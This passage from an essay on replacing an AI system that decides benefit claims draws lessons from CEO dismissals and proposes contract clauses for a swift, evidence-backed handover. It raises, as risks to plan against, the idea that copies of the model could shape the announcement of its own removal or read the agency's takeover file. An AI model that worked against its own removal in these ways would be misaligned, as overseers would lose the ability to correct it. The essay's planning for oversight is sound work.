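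The award also requires Musk to help the board plan his succession, but only as a condition of earning the last two of the 12 stages. A plan in place before the vote would have helped shareholders judge how much they needed him.

### Preparing to dismiss

Many boards start planning seriously for a new chief executive only 12 to 18 months before a change, according to Russell Reynolds Associates, which recommends three to five years. The firm sells help with succession, so it benefits when companies plan more. Still, *Changing of the Guards*, a study of American public companies, found that those with succession plans faced less uncertainty when the chief executive changed and learned faster how good the new one was. Well-run companies may be more likely to have a plan, which could explain part of the difference.

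A successor has to want the job and be able to start at once. The benefits agency's second supplier meets both conditions, but the agency also needs someone to run the handover who, unlike Murati, doesn't hope to reverse it. The agency can test a replacement system on the same claims as the old one before it decides, whereas a board can't run the same year under two chief executives. Testing removes much of the uncertainty that discourages boards from dismissing people.

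The evidence should be ready before the decision, in a form outsiders can follow. A list of thirty wrongly refused claims, each with the rule the system misread, would persuade more people than a statement that the agency had lost confidence in its supplier. Clause 23 lets the head of the agency end the contract without giving a reason, but her staff and the claimants will still want one.

She also needs the second supplier, the bank, the post room and the examiners to cooperate, and she should find out whether any of them would refuse before she acts. A few people at each can agree to a general takeover plan long in advance, without knowing whether or when she will use it. This avoids most of the risk of a leak.

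The agency's great advantage is its control over the first days after a dismissal. OpenAI's directors couldn't stop Altman from calling colleagues and investors, but the agency can withdraw the system's credentials before telling the vendor anything, so the system will have stopped by the time anyone objects.

### Shares, careers and copies

An AI system has no shares or career to lose, whereas dismissed executives who go on to run another company end up at one about 90% smaller, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The vendor loses money when a customer leaves, but if the benefits agency provides 2% of its revenue, the vendor can survive a dismissal far more easily than the agency can.

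The 50 examiners can't follow the system to another employer, the way OpenAI's staff threatened to follow Altman. But the vendor's engineers can leave, and they may be the only people who know how parts of the service work. The system's users may also object, as GPT-4o's did, and they can complain to legislators. The head of the agency could face a version of the personal costs that Taylor attributes to directors. She probably wouldn't lose a friend by removing the AI, but if she championed it, she would have to admit a mistake.

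Removing an AI model from one job can leave copies of it working in others. OpenAI's board didn't have this problem with Altman, who held no other post there once he was out. But the model that decides claims might also power the examiners' search tool, the translation service and the assistant that drafts the agency's press releases. If the agency removes it from claims alone, the same model could help write the announcement of its removal. Removing it everywhere could stop work unrelated to the fault, so the agency has to decide in advance which copies must go.

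The mandate could add four clauses:

41. Any proposal to adapt the agency's files or tools to one supplier's system states what the result would be worth with another supplier, and what an alternative that works with any supplier would cost.
42. The agency names a handover manager and a deputy. They keep a file with the evidence against each supplier, the takeover plan, draft letters to claimants, and a list of every tool built on each supplier's model. No supplier's model may read the file, and the national auditor checks it each quarter.
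43. If the head of the agency removes a supplier for a serious fault, engineers withdraw its credentials before anyone tells the supplier. She publishes the evidence the same day, without claimants' personal details.
44. For 30 days after such a removal, reinstating the supplier takes the signatures of three key holders. Its new terms may not be better for it than the old ones.

Clause 44 covers the weeks when the pressure to reverse the decision will be greatest. OpenAI's board gave in to similar pressure after five days, and here the backlog will grow for two weeks even if the second supplier takes over as quickly as it did in the rehearsal.
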